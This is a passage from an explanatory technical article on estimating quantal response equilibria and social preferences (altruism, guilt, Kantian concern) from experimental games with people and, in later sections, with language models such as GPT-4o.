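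Suppose 90 of 100 people cooperate in this stag hunt. On the principal branch, the best fit is λ = 0, with a log-likelihood of −69.3. On the second branch, 90% cooperation is an exact QRE at λ = 6.28, with a log-likelihood of −32.5. A researcher who searched only the principal branch would conclude that the group was choosing at random. A complete search calculates the likelihood along every branch and keeps the highest value.

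The empirical payoff approach gives the right estimate here even if the researcher doesn't know that the second branch exists. With 90% cooperation, ΔU is 0.35, so the estimate is log(0.9/0.1)/0.35 = 6.28. The approach does less well if 60 people cooperate. Defecting then pays slightly more, but most people cooperate, so the estimate is λ = 0. The equilibrium correspondence approach instead gives an infinite λ, at the Nash equilibrium with two-thirds cooperation. The two approaches disagree in the same way on Ochs's last block.

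Finding every branch is the hard part. A researcher can start from a known Nash equilibrium at a large λ and trace its branch back towards smaller λ, but in a large game some Nash equilibria may be unknown.

### Adding altruism

The researcher estimates utility coefficients with an outer search. For each candidate altruism weight a, the researcher recalculates the utilities, traces the QREs of the resulting game, and records the highest log-likelihood among them. The estimate of a is the candidate with the highest recorded log-likelihood.

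Take the previous section's two-game example, in which 40 of 100 people cooperate when R = 3 and 50 of another 100 cooperate when R = 4. That section assumed that players in the first game believed p = 0.5. If their beliefs come from equilibrium, the outer search gives:

| Altruism weight a | Best λ | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.19 | −137.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | −137.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | −136.8 |
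| 0.25 | 0.81 | −136.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | −137.1 |

The best-fitting a is 0.25, as before, but λ is 0.81 instead of 0.65. Players who expect 40% cooperation are closer to indifferent than players who expect 50%, so explaining the same choices takes a higher λ. The differences in log-likelihood are small, unsurprisingly, since 200 choices couldn't rule out selfishness when beliefs were fixed either.

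Turocy used the same procedure for risk aversion, with 100 candidate values. Each added coefficient multiplies the number of curves to trace, so a grid of 100 values for each of three coefficients would require a million curves. With empirical payoffs, estimating a motive like altruism requires no outer search. The researcher calculates the two payoff differences at the observed frequencies and runs the logistic regression from the previous section once.

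The outer search can also change which branches exist. With a = 0.5, the example game is chicken, and asymmetric QREs, in which one role cooperates more than the other, split off from the symmetric branch at a bifurcation where λ is about 2.7. Path-following normally continues straight through this point. Bland and Turocy warn that the computed direction of the curve reverses sign there, and that home-made programs that don't check for this can get stuck. If the experimenter drew all the players from one group and matched them at random, it makes sense to keep to the symmetric branch. If the players had fixed roles, the search should also include the asymmetric branches.

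### Gambit and Bayesian estimation

The free game-theory package Gambit can estimate λ from the game and the number of times players chose each action. It returns the best-fitting QRE on the principal branch, its λ and the log-likelihood, so it would miss the second branch in the stag hunt. Gambit also offers the empirical payoff approach, with a warning that its estimates usually deviate systematically.

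Gambit needs counts because likelihood-ratio tests depend on the sample size. Percentages would give the right λ but the wrong log-likelihood. Gambit's tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* refits Ochs's first block and notes that the log-likelihoods McKelvey and Palfrey published are exactly ten times as large as its own. This factor doesn't affect the estimate of λ, but it would multiply every likelihood-ratio statistic by ten.

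Bayesian estimation combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for λ and the utility coefficients. The software draws many candidate values, solves for the QRE at each one, and keeps values in proportion to how well they fit the data and the prior. In an *Application* chapter of his textbook, Bland applies this to a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person pays a cost. The average λ was 11.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2, close to the maximum likelihood estimate of 11.0. Halving the prior median from 10 to 5 barely changed the result. Bland then adds a warm glow from volunteering that differs between people, so the program has to average over those differences each time it solves for the equilibrium.

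*Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a way to look for branches without knowing a starting point on each. The program draws choice probabilities at random and penalises each draw by its distance from the logit responses to it. The penalty is zero only at a QRE, so the draws gather around the equilibria, and runs that start in different places can find different branches.

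This becomes a problem when fitting data. Bland tested the method on an asymmetric game of chicken, using 100 invented choices for each role. Three of the four runs settled near the data, with λ between 0.41 and 0.45. The fourth stayed on the wrong branch with λ = 3.17, where the log posterior density was about 140 lower. Standard checks flagged the disagreement. A different sampler, which lets each run jump using the positions of the others, brought all the runs to the right branch.

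## Sequential and repeated dilemmas

In the games so far, both players choose once, without seeing what the other does. If one player moves first, or if the game lasts many rounds, a choice can also affect what happens later, so ΔU has to include those effects.

McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games with several stages in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In their agent quantal response equilibrium (agent QRE), players make a separate logit choice, with new errors, at each decision they reach. When valuing each action, they allow for the errors that everyone, including themselves, will make later. The name comes from treating each decision as if a different agent made it for the player.

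### A first mover and a second mover

Suppose the players in the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) move in turn, and the second mover sees the first mover's choice before responding. With λ = 1, we can solve the game from the end:

1. After cooperation, the second mover gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. ΔU is −2, so the second mover cooperates 12% of the time.
2. After defection, the second mover gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. ΔU is −1, so the second mover cooperates 27% of the time.
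3. The first mover therefore expects 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 points from cooperating and 0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 1 = 2.08 from defecting. ΔU is −1.72, so the first mover cooperates 15% of the time.

The first mover in a sequential dilemma cooperates less often than players in the simultaneous game, who cooperate 23% of the time, because the second mover is more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation. Each step of the calculation has only one solution, so the game has exactly one agent QRE at every λ. Second movers see the first mover's choice before making their own, so a researcher can estimate λ from second movers' choices without knowing anyone's beliefs.

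People usually do the reverse of this selfish prediction and cooperate more after cooperation than after defection. The prediction arises because a second mover gains T − R = 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and only P − S = 1 by defecting against a defector. In the laboratory game with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0, those gains are 2 and 3.5. Selfish players with λ = 0.4 would then cooperate 31% of the time after cooperation and 20% after defection, which looks like reciprocity. A game in which T − R exceeds P − S is therefore a better test of whether second movers are reciprocating or making mistakes.

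The prediction also depends on how the experimenter collects the choices. Many experimenters use the strategy method, in which second movers say in advance how they would respond to each possible first move. If we treat the whole plan as one logit choice, the QRE at λ = 1 has second movers cooperating with a cooperator 38% of the time and with a defector 32% of the time, so the same selfish players, with the same λ, now appear to be conditional cooperators. The rates differ because the first mover cooperates only 24% of the time, and the planned response to cooperation therefore usually has no effect on the second mover's payoff.

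### The centipede game

The best-known estimates of agent QRE come from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Selfish players who make no errors would take at the first stage. In the four-move version, the first player can start by taking 40 cents and leaving the second player 10. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps who gets the larger one. If nobody takes, the first player gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

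McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to an experiment they had published in 1992. The table shows how often players who reached each stage took the money, and the fitted rates from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Erratum* (2015). The observed rate for the fifth stage is calculated from the erratum's counts, because the printed rate repeats the fourth stage's. λ is expressed per dollar.

| Stage | Four moves, observed | Agent QRE, λ = 1.70 | Six moves, observed | Agent QRE, λ = 0.61 |
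| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 7% | 25% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 53% | 48% |
| 5 | | | 73% | 84% |
| 6 | | | 85% | 98% |

In the four-move game, the second player gains $1.60 by taking at the last stage, so the model predicts a take rate of 94%. At the third stage, the first player can take $1.60 or pass. Passing is worth $1.15 on average, because 6% of the time the second player will pass by mistake and leave the first player $6.40. The two values are close enough that the first player passes about a third of the time. One stage earlier, the second player gets 80 cents by taking but $1.26 on average by passing, so a small chance of a late mistake can make early passing profitable.

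In the four-move game, agent QRE has a log-likelihood of −425, compared with −527 for random choice. A tremble model, in which players follow the Nash equilibrium with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random, fits no better than random choice. In the six-move game, the log-likelihood is −534 for agent QRE and −797 for random choice.

McKelvey and Palfrey concluded that agent QRE could account for behavior previously attributed to altruism. The first row of the table counts against this conclusion, because the model predicts far more taking at the first stage than occurred. They also fitted a version in which a few players are altruists who always pass. The best fit has 4% altruists in the four-move game and 3% in the six-move game, and it raises the log-likelihoods to −402.5 and −454.4, which are large improvements for one extra parameter. The estimate of λ also rises, from 1.70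 to 3.31 in the shorter game and from 0.61 to 1.33 in the longer one, so leaving out the altruists had roughly halved it.

The two games also need different values of λ, perhaps because the pot in the longer game grows four times as large. Logit players become much more precise as the stakes double from stage to stage, but real players' precision increased less. Goeree and colleagues used a ratio rule that raises each expected payoff to the power λ, so doubling all the payoffs doesn't change the choice probabilities. They fitted both games with a single λ of 1.16. By my calculation from their formula, the rule gives a take rate of 69% at the last stage of the four-move game, which is closer to the observed 75%, but only 37% at the third stage, where 64% took.

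Errors may also decrease with practice. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) reanalyzes the 1992 data and finds that players on average move towards the equilibrium as they repeat the game. A single λ estimated for the whole session averages over this change.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way choices are collected affects how people play. The same people played six centipede games under three methods: moving in turn, stating a complete plan, and stating only the stage at which they would take. People took later under the third method. Play under the first two methods did not differ significantly in five of the six games, which suggests that people stating a complete plan may consider each stage much as they would on reaching it. Agent QRE fitted the choices less well than a model in which players have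 limited levels of reasoning, make logit errors, and revise their opinion of the other player as the game goes on.

### Payoffs from later rounds

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects may gain 2 points now but lose the other player's cooperation for the rest of the game. The expected loss depends on the probability δ of another round and on how the other player responds to defection.

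Suppose the other player uses Grim, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. In the example game, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting throughout is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The difference is

ΔU = (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ)

which is positive when δ is above one half. With δ = 0.75, ΔU is +4. If the other player instead cooperates unconditionally, defecting forever gains 2 points a round, and ΔU is −8. As long as both players keep cooperating, the record of play looks the same in either case, so a researcher has to assume or find out which strategy the player expected to face.

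Uncertainty about the other's strategy turns the repeated dilemma into a stag hunt. Let the other player use Grim with probability p and otherwise always defect. A player who chooses between these two strategies has, with δ = 0.75,

ΔU = 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

At p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the player cooperates in the first round 82% of the time, compared with 18% in the one-shot game. A researcher who fitted the one-shot payoffs to these choices would get λ = 0.

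*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) removed the uncertainty by telling people they were playing against a computer that used Grim. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points, mutual defection 30 and defecting on a cooperator 120, so cooperation was again the better plan only if δ was above one half. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. The participants had little reason to be altruistic towards a computer, and they clearly responded to future payoffs.

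Participants' choices didn't fit a simple logit model with a constant λ. Permanent cooperation earns 40 points less than permanent defection at δ = 0.1 (ΔU = −40) and 60 points more at δ = 0.7 (ΔU = +60). The cooperation rates imply λ = 0.056 per point at δ = 0.1 and 0.019 at δ = 0.7. This may be partly because people don't stick to either plan. About half (52%) cooperated at least once after defecting, which can only lose points against Grim. Others began by cooperating and defected later, perhaps because they were guessing when the game would end.

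### Strategies that depend on the last round

Kozitsina, Kozitsin and Menshikov (2022), in *Mutual cooperation and tolerance to defection in the context of socialization*, built future payoffs into QRE by restricting players to Markov strategies, which depend only on the previous round. A strategy has two parts: the probability c of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the probability d of cooperating after the other defected. If both players use the same strategy, their long-run cooperation rate p satisfies p = cp + d(1 − p), so

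p = d / (1 − c + d)

The logit rule then applies to each part of the strategy. To find d, the player compares the long-run average payoff from always cooperating after a defection with the payoff from never doing so, holding c and the other player's strategy fixed:

d = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[U(d = 1) − U(d = 0)]))

The equation for c has the same form. In equilibrium, both players have the same c and d, and these values solve both equations.

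Kozitsina and colleagues compared this equilibrium with 14 experiments in Moscow, each with 12 students who had not met before. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The students played 11 to 22 rounds, then learned each other's names, talked about themselves and split into two groups of six. Each group chose a name, and the students then played another 15 to 20 rounds within their groups.

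| | Cooperation | After the other cooperated (c) | After the other defected (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before socializing | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| After socializing | 58% | 67% | 43% |

On a graph of c against d, the QRE for λ near 4 separates most of the points recorded before the students socialized from those recorded afterward. Kozitsina and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a coincidence. They also conclude that a low λ can describe high cooperation, and that socializing reduced the students' rationality.

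Their equations don't support the first conclusion. At λ = 1, the solution is c = 0.39 and d = 0.27, which gives long-run cooperation of 31%. At λ = 4, cooperation is 26%. Even at λ = 0 it is only 50%, below the students' 58%. A simpler explanation for the increase is that students who had just got to know each other cared more about each other's payoffs, a concern that the utility function leaves out.

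The experiments also differ from the model because the computer drew new pairs every round. Players didn't know who their partner was, and the chance of meeting the same person in the next round was 1 in 11 before socializing and 1 in 5 afterwards. The model assumes that the same two players keep meeting, so that defecting in one round affects how the partner behaves in later rounds. The game therefore lacked most of the future payoffs in the model's ΔU.

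### Estimating which strategies people use

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced a different approach in 2011, now known as strategy frequency estimation. The researcher lists some plausible strategies and estimates what share of people use each one. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, describe the likelihood in detail. Each person follows one strategy throughout but sometimes does the opposite of what it prescribes, with probability

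e = 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ))

where σ is an estimated noise parameter. To get the likelihood of a person's choices under a given strategy, the researcher multiplies together a factor of 1 − e for each choice that matches it and a factor of e for each one that doesn't. The likelihood for the person is the average of these products over all the strategies, weighted by the estimated shares.

For example, suppose half the population plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and half always defects. The error probability is 10% per move. A player whose partner chose C, D, D, C chose C, C, D, D. Tit-for-tat prescribes exactly these moves, so their probability under that strategy is 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Under "always defect", two of the four moves are errors, so the probability is 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.008. The likelihood of the player's moves is the average of the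 two, 0.33, and the probability that the player was using tit-for-tat is 99%.

The formula for e has the form of a logit rule but contains no payoffs. It compares the strategy's prescribed action, coded as +1 or −1, with a random error. A player is equally likely to depart from tit-for-tat whether doing so loses them one point or a hundred, so e is the probability of a tremble around a strategy. A small σ means that people consistently follow some strategy on the list, but that strategy could still earn them very little.

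Payoffs can still affect the estimated shares. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. When the benefit of cooperation to the other player was only 1.5 times its cost, too low for any cooperative equilibrium, people cooperated 32% of the time, and "always defect" was the most common strategy. With higher benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, and many used lenient strategies, retaliating only after two or three defections.

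The computer's reversals also made the strategies easier to identify. If two people always cooperate, Grim, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation all fit their choices perfectly, but after an accidental defection the three strategies predict different choices. The estimates still depend on which strategies are on the list, and Fudenberg and colleagues expanded theirs to 20 after asking participants how they had played.

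*Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) also relaxes the original method's assumption that everyone trembles equally often. We could estimate a λ that does measure responsiveness to payoffs by applying the logit rule to the choice of strategy, but this requires knowing which strategies people expect others to play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* infers these expectations from the beliefs that participants state in each round. Most participants chose strategies that were reasonable given their beliefs, though they tended to underestimate how many others would use less cooperative strategies.

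### Language models that cooperate with λ = 0

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ for seven language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example game. The models played 400 games in pairs and exchanged messages before each choice. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number, so the models didn't know when the game would end.

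The researchers needed a value for ΔU in each round, and built one from fixed rules. The belief κ that the other player will cooperate starts at 0.5. After each round, the new belief is 0.7 times the old one, plus 0.3 if the other player cooperated. The index adds a term for the future to the immediate expected payoff:

ΔU = −(1 + κ) + 0.1 × min(1, r/10) × 2G

Here r is the number of rounds remaining, 2 is the difference per round between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and G adds up future rounds with a discount factor of 0.91. The factor of 0.1 greatly reduces the weight on the future. If G covers the remaining rounds and the other player always cooperates, the index is close to zero in the first round, favors defection by about half a point in round 5, and favors it by about 2 points in round 15.

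The models still mostly cooperated, with an average cooperation rate among valid responses of between 89% and 95% in every block of rounds. The estimated λ was zero for all six models with usable data, with upper confidence limits of 0.002 or less.

These models weren't choosing at random. A constant cooperation rate of 92%, the average over all valid responses, fits their choices better than λ = 0, with a log-likelihood of −0.28 per choice compared with −0.69. The estimate is zero because the index favors defection on average, the models kept cooperating, and the estimation doesn't allow a negative λ. The same thing happens when a researcher fits the selfish model to altruists. The narrow confidence limits mean only that the data firmly reject positive values of λ for this index.

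A different index could easily change the estimate. With a weight of 0.3 on the future instead of 0.1, ΔU would favor cooperation for roughly the first eight rounds, and the same steady cooperation would give a positive λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun describe the weight as a design choice and don't interpret λ as a measure of rationality. The models may have been responding to future payoffs, or they may have tended to cooperate largely regardless of payoffs.

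The first version of the paper reported λ = 1.10 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That estimate came from a software error. The researchers had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning before answering. It returned nothing in 1,498 of its 1,920 turns, and the program that read the answers recorded each empty response as a defection. Because the index favored defection, these errors made the model appear to follow its payoffs. They also made overall cooperation appear to fall from 90% to 76% during the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error by checking the original transcripts and withdrew the estimate.

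Even with a correct index, a language model's estimated rationality parameter depends on its decoder temperature τ. The model chooses each token with a logit rule, in which τ divides the token scores. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and its scores for "cooperate" and "defect" differ by λ₀ΔU. The log-odds of cooperating are then (λ₀/τ)ΔU, so a researcher would estimate λ₀/τ. Halving the temperature would double the estimate without changing the model. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature also affects the reasoning, so the relationship is less simple.

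All the games in the main experiment used a temperature of 1, so the two sources of noise can't be separated. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a bluffing game, but ten games at each setting were too few to show a clear effect. They suggest using the token probabilities, which would show how strongly a model favors each answer before the decoder adds randomness.

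## Joint estimates from people and language models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun fixed the utility index in advance and estimated only λ. Researchers can instead use the same choices to estimate what players value as well. Charness and Rabin did this in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), using 903 choices by students in Barcelona and Berkeley. In each choice, a player picked one of two ways to divide money with another person, sometimes after that person had made a move. The player's utility put some weight on the other person's payoff and the rest on the player's own, and the weight could depend on who received more.

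| Utility | Weight on other when ahead | Weight on other when behind | λ per unit | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff only | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | −593.4 |
| Same weight always | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.005 | −574.5 |
| Weight only when ahead | 0.42 | 0 | 0.014 | −527.9 |
| Separate weights | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.014 | −527.7 |

The estimate of λ more than triples once the model allows for generosity by players who are ahead. Part of the increase comes from scale, because a player who is ahead now puts a weight of only 0.58 on their own payoff. Even with this lower weight, that player's choices respond to their own payoff about twice as strongly as in the selfish model (0.58 × 0.014 = 0.008).

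Two of the games show where the selfish model predicts badly. In one, players could take 700 and leave the other person 200, or give both of them 600. The equal split was chosen by 73% of players, compared with predictions of 40% from the selfish model and 82% from the third model in the table. In the other game, players could accept 200 while the other person got 800, or leave both with nothing. All 36 accepted. The selfish model can explain the generosity in games like the first only with a low λ, so it predicts that 31% will reject the money in this one, while the third model predicts 6%.

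The estimate of λ is hard to express in money, since a unit was worth one cent in Berkeley and about 0.7 cents in Barcelona. Charness and Rabin warn that the noise in their model accounts only crudely for differences between people. They had too few choices from each person to estimate those differences.

### Pooled, individual and mixture estimates

Charness and Rabin pooled the choices in their estimates, treating them as if one person had made them all. This can make a group of consistent people look noisy. Suppose half the players are selfish, half have an altruism weight of 0.8, and all have λ = 2. They play the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) with p = 0.5, and again with R = 4. In the first game 49% cooperate, and in the second 55% do. A pooled logit model fits these rates perfectly with an altruism weight of 0.40 and λ = 0.37. The altruism weight is close to the group's average,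 but λ is less than a fifth of its true value.

Estimating each person separately avoids this, but it takes many choices per person, and some people's estimates will be infinite or wildly imprecise. A finite mixture model is a compromise. It assumes that the population contains a small number K of types, each with its own utility coefficients and its own λ. If Lₖᵢ is the probability of all of person i's choices under type k, and φₖ is that type's share of the population, the log-likelihood is

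ℓ = Σᵢ log(φ₁L₁ᵢ + φ₂L₂ᵢ + … + φ_K L_Kᵢ)

Strategy frequency estimation has the same structure, with strategies in place of utility functions. The sum over types is inside the logarithm because the researcher doesn't know each person's type but assumes it stays the same throughout.

After fitting the model, the researcher can calculate how likely each person is to belong to each type. In the two-game example, someone who cooperates in both games is an altruist with probability 99.4%, and someone who defects in both is selfish with probability 99.9%. Someone who defects when R = 3 and cooperates when R = 4 is harder to classify, with a 62% probability of being selfish.

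The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, calculates each person's type probabilities, re-estimates each type's coefficients using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates settle. It can stop at a local peak of the likelihood, so researchers run it from many starting points. Adding types never lowers the best likelihood, so most criteria for choosing K, the number of types, penalise extra parameters, and some also penalise ambiguous classifications.

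Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, applied this method to 174 students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two allocations and faced the same choices again three months later. In a third of the choices, the other person had no move. In the rest, the other person had given up a fixed allocation to let the student choose, which could be kind or unkind. Either way, the student's choice determined both payoffs, so the researchers didn't need to know anyone's beliefs.

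Three types fitted best, and their characteristics were stable over the three months:

- Strong altruists, about 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind.
- Moderate altruists, about 50%, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- Behindness-averse students, about 10%, would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from someone who was ahead of them, and were otherwise roughly selfish.

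A pooled model of the same students estimates moderate altruism and can account for the last group's behavior only as error. No purely selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have found one if it had existed. The students may not be typical in other ways. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 members of a German internet panel in which about two thirds disliked being ahead as well as being behind, which none of the three types does.

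The types also predicted behavior in new games almost as well as individual estimates did, using 12 preference parameters for the 160 students instead of 640. However, the model wrongly predicted that behindness-averse students would never return money to someone who trusted them. They did so when it was only moderately expensive.

### Eighteen games in Tilburg

Allocation choices like these can't separate altruism from Kantian concern, so Van Leeuwen and Alger used games in which both players move. Their 18 games were six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In the trust games, the first mover either ends the game, which gives each player P, or invests. The second mover can then give back, so that both get R, or keep the money, which leaves the investor with S and the second mover with T. In the ultimatum games, the first mover either splits the money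 equally or proposes T for themselves and P for the other player, who can refuse and leave both with S.

Participants didn't know which role they would have, so they stated a plan for both. In a sequential dilemma, a plan specifies whether to cooperate as first mover, as second mover after cooperation, and as second mover after defection, which makes eight possible plans. Participants then stated their beliefs about what others would do at each point. The logit rule applies to whole plans, and utility combines envy, guilt and Kantian concern. The Kantian term is what a player would earn on average across the two roles if the other player followed the same plan.

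A trust game with T = 90, P = 30 and S = 10 shows how this separates the motives. A participant might be willing to return money as second mover but be sure that others would keep it. If R rises from 50 to 70, such a participant has no new reason to invest if they are altruistic or inequity-averse, because they don't expect to receive R. A Kantian participant does have a new reason, because R is what each player would get if everyone followed the participant's plan.

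Removing Kantian concern from the pooled model lowers the log-likelihood from −2,441 to −2,477. Estimated envy falls from 0.16 to 0.06, estimated guilt rises from 0.24 to 0.32, and λ barely changes.

The pooled noise parameter was 7.19 points, so λ is 1/7.19, or 0.14 per point. A point was worth 17 eurocents, which makes λ about 0.82 per euro.

The pooled estimates come from the main sample of 112 people, which excludes 24 with extreme individual estimates, but the average choices and beliefs that Van Leeuwen and Alger report cover all 136 participants. Using all 136 makes little difference to the pooled model. The noise parameter is then 7.89, which makes λ 0.13, and none of the three utility coefficients changes by more than 0.02.

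Splitting the 112 people into two types raises the log-likelihood by 187, for five extra parameters.

| | Share | Envy | Guilt | Kantian concern | λ per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Type with guilt | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Type without guilt | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

People without guilt planned to defect throughout in 84% of their sequential dilemmas, compared with 40% for the others. Their λ is twice as high, but they didn't necessarily pay closer attention to payoffs. A person who makes much the same choice in every game can also get a high λ if the model ranks that choice first.

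Adding a third type, the 17% of people with strong guilt (0.47) and almost no envy, improves the fit further. Three types score best on one of Van Leeuwen and Alger's criteria, and two score best on another. As in Zurich, neither model contains a purely selfish type. However, when they chose the best model for each person, pure self-interest fit best for 21 of the 112. They suggest that 18 games may be too few to detect weaker motives in one person.

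In Van Leeuwen and Alger's two-type model, the classification of people is more robust than the estimates of what each type wants. When they replaced stated beliefs with the actual frequencies of play, much as in the empirical payoff approach, 98 of the 112 people stayed in the same type. But the people who previously had no guilt now appeared spiteful, in that they liked being ahead, and had a stronger Kantian concern.

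As a further test, they estimated each model on 17 games and predicted the choices in the remaining one. The table shows the percentage of plans predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 21%.

| Motives in the model | Pooled | Two types | Three types | Individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff only | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Envy and guilt | 44.0 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Envy, guilt and Kantian concern | 47.9 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
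| Envy, guilt and reciprocity | 45.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 59.1 |

In the pooled column, every model with social motives predicts worse than pure self-interest. A single set of moderate coefficients can match a group's average behavior but describe few of its members. With types or individual estimates, social motives improve predictions by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Once the model allows for types, adding Kantian concern to envy and guilt improves predictions by at most 1.6 points, much less than its effect on in-sample fit might suggest. Kantian concern helped more in the one-type and two-type models when Van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for risk aversion.

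### The same model fitted to GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave the same 18 games to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They ran each game 50 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time, and asked the model for a plan and its beliefs. They wanted a baseline before fine-tuning the model to follow selfish or Kantian utility functions.

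| | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kantian concern | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise (points) | 7.19 | 1.77 |
| λ per point | 0.14 | 0.57 |

By these estimates, GPT-4o follows its utility function four times as closely as people follow theirs. Yet its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. In the sequential dilemmas, it cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, 98% after cooperation and 2% after defection. For people, the rates were 30%, 31% and 6%. (Lu and colleagues label the human averages as covering 112 people, but the numbers are those for all 136.)

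The four sequential dilemmas with T = 90 and S = 10 show how a high λ and unresponsive choices can go together. Take the one with R = 65, and compare two plans that differ only in how they respond to cooperation. GPT-4o's average stated belief was that 48% of first movers cooperate, so that is how often the difference matters. Cooperating then changes utility in three ways:

- It gives up 25 points of the player's own payoff. Multiplied by 0.48, and by the 0.946 weight that Kantian concern leaves on actual payoffs, this is −11.4.
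- It avoids being 80 points ahead. With guilt of 0.61, this is worth 0.61 × 80 × 0.48 = 23.4.
- If both players followed the plan, they would earn 130 points together instead of 100. With Kantian concern of 0.054, this is worth 1.6.

The total is ΔU = 13.7. (This adds the payoffs from the two roles. Averaging them would halve both the utilities and the noise parameter.) Dividing by the noise parameter gives log-odds of 7.7 and a predicted cooperation rate of 99.96%. The same calculation for the other three games gives:

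| Reward R | ΔU for GPT-4o | Predicted for GPT-4o | Observed for GPT-4o | Observed for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 2.6 | 81% | 90% | 15% |
| 55 | 8.7 | 99.3% | 100% | 20% |
| 65 | 13.7 | 99.96% | 98% | 31% |
| 75 | 22.4 | over 99.99% | 100% | 40% |

For cooperation to be the better response even when R = 45, guilt has to be above about 0.55. With guilt estimated that high, nearly every cooperative choice is the one with higher utility, so a high λ gives a higher likelihood. But the predicted probabilities are then so close to 100% that raising the reward can't increase them much. At R = 65, one more point of utility raises GPT-4o's predicted cooperation by about 0.02 percentage points. With the pooled human estimates and average human beliefs, it raises predicted cooperation by about 3.5 percentage points, although λ is only a quarter as large.

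A fixed rule of returning cooperation whatever the payoffs would produce almost the same record. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o may be applying a rule such as "cooperate when possible". Distinguishing the rule from strong guilt would require games in which the two lead to different choices. For example, with T = 90, R = 35 and S = 10, a player with the estimated coefficients and a belief of one half would return cooperation only about 14% of the time.

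GPT-4o's choices did respond to payoffs in one of the 18 games. It accepted at least 96% of the unequal offers in the other five ultimatum games, but only 54% when the offer gave the proposer 85 points and GPT-4o 15. Refusing left both with 10. Choices were nearly unanimous in most other situations, so a few cases like this strongly influence the estimates of λ and envy.

Changing the hypothetical value of a point from 50 cents to $50 or $5,000 did not change the results. A constant λ per dollar would predict a large change in the games where choices were mixed, so reporting λ per point is safer here.

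The standard errors are small, at 0.014 for guilt and 0.08 for the noise parameter, but they too measure only sampling error. Lu and colleagues caution that the estimates are "pseudo-true values", which summarize the system's behavior within the assumed model and don't reveal its true preferences.

With the same prompts, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved very differently from GPT-4o. Their cooperation rates were close to zero except as second movers in the ultimatum games, where accepting an unequal offer also pays more than rejecting it. They also expected little cooperation from others. The selfish model fits this pattern well, so GPT-4o's apparent guilt is not a general feature of language models.

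### Preferences, planning and habit

If a model treats all departures from utility maximization as one kind of noise, a habit or short-sightedness may appear in its estimates as a preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated several of these influences together using three open-weight language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

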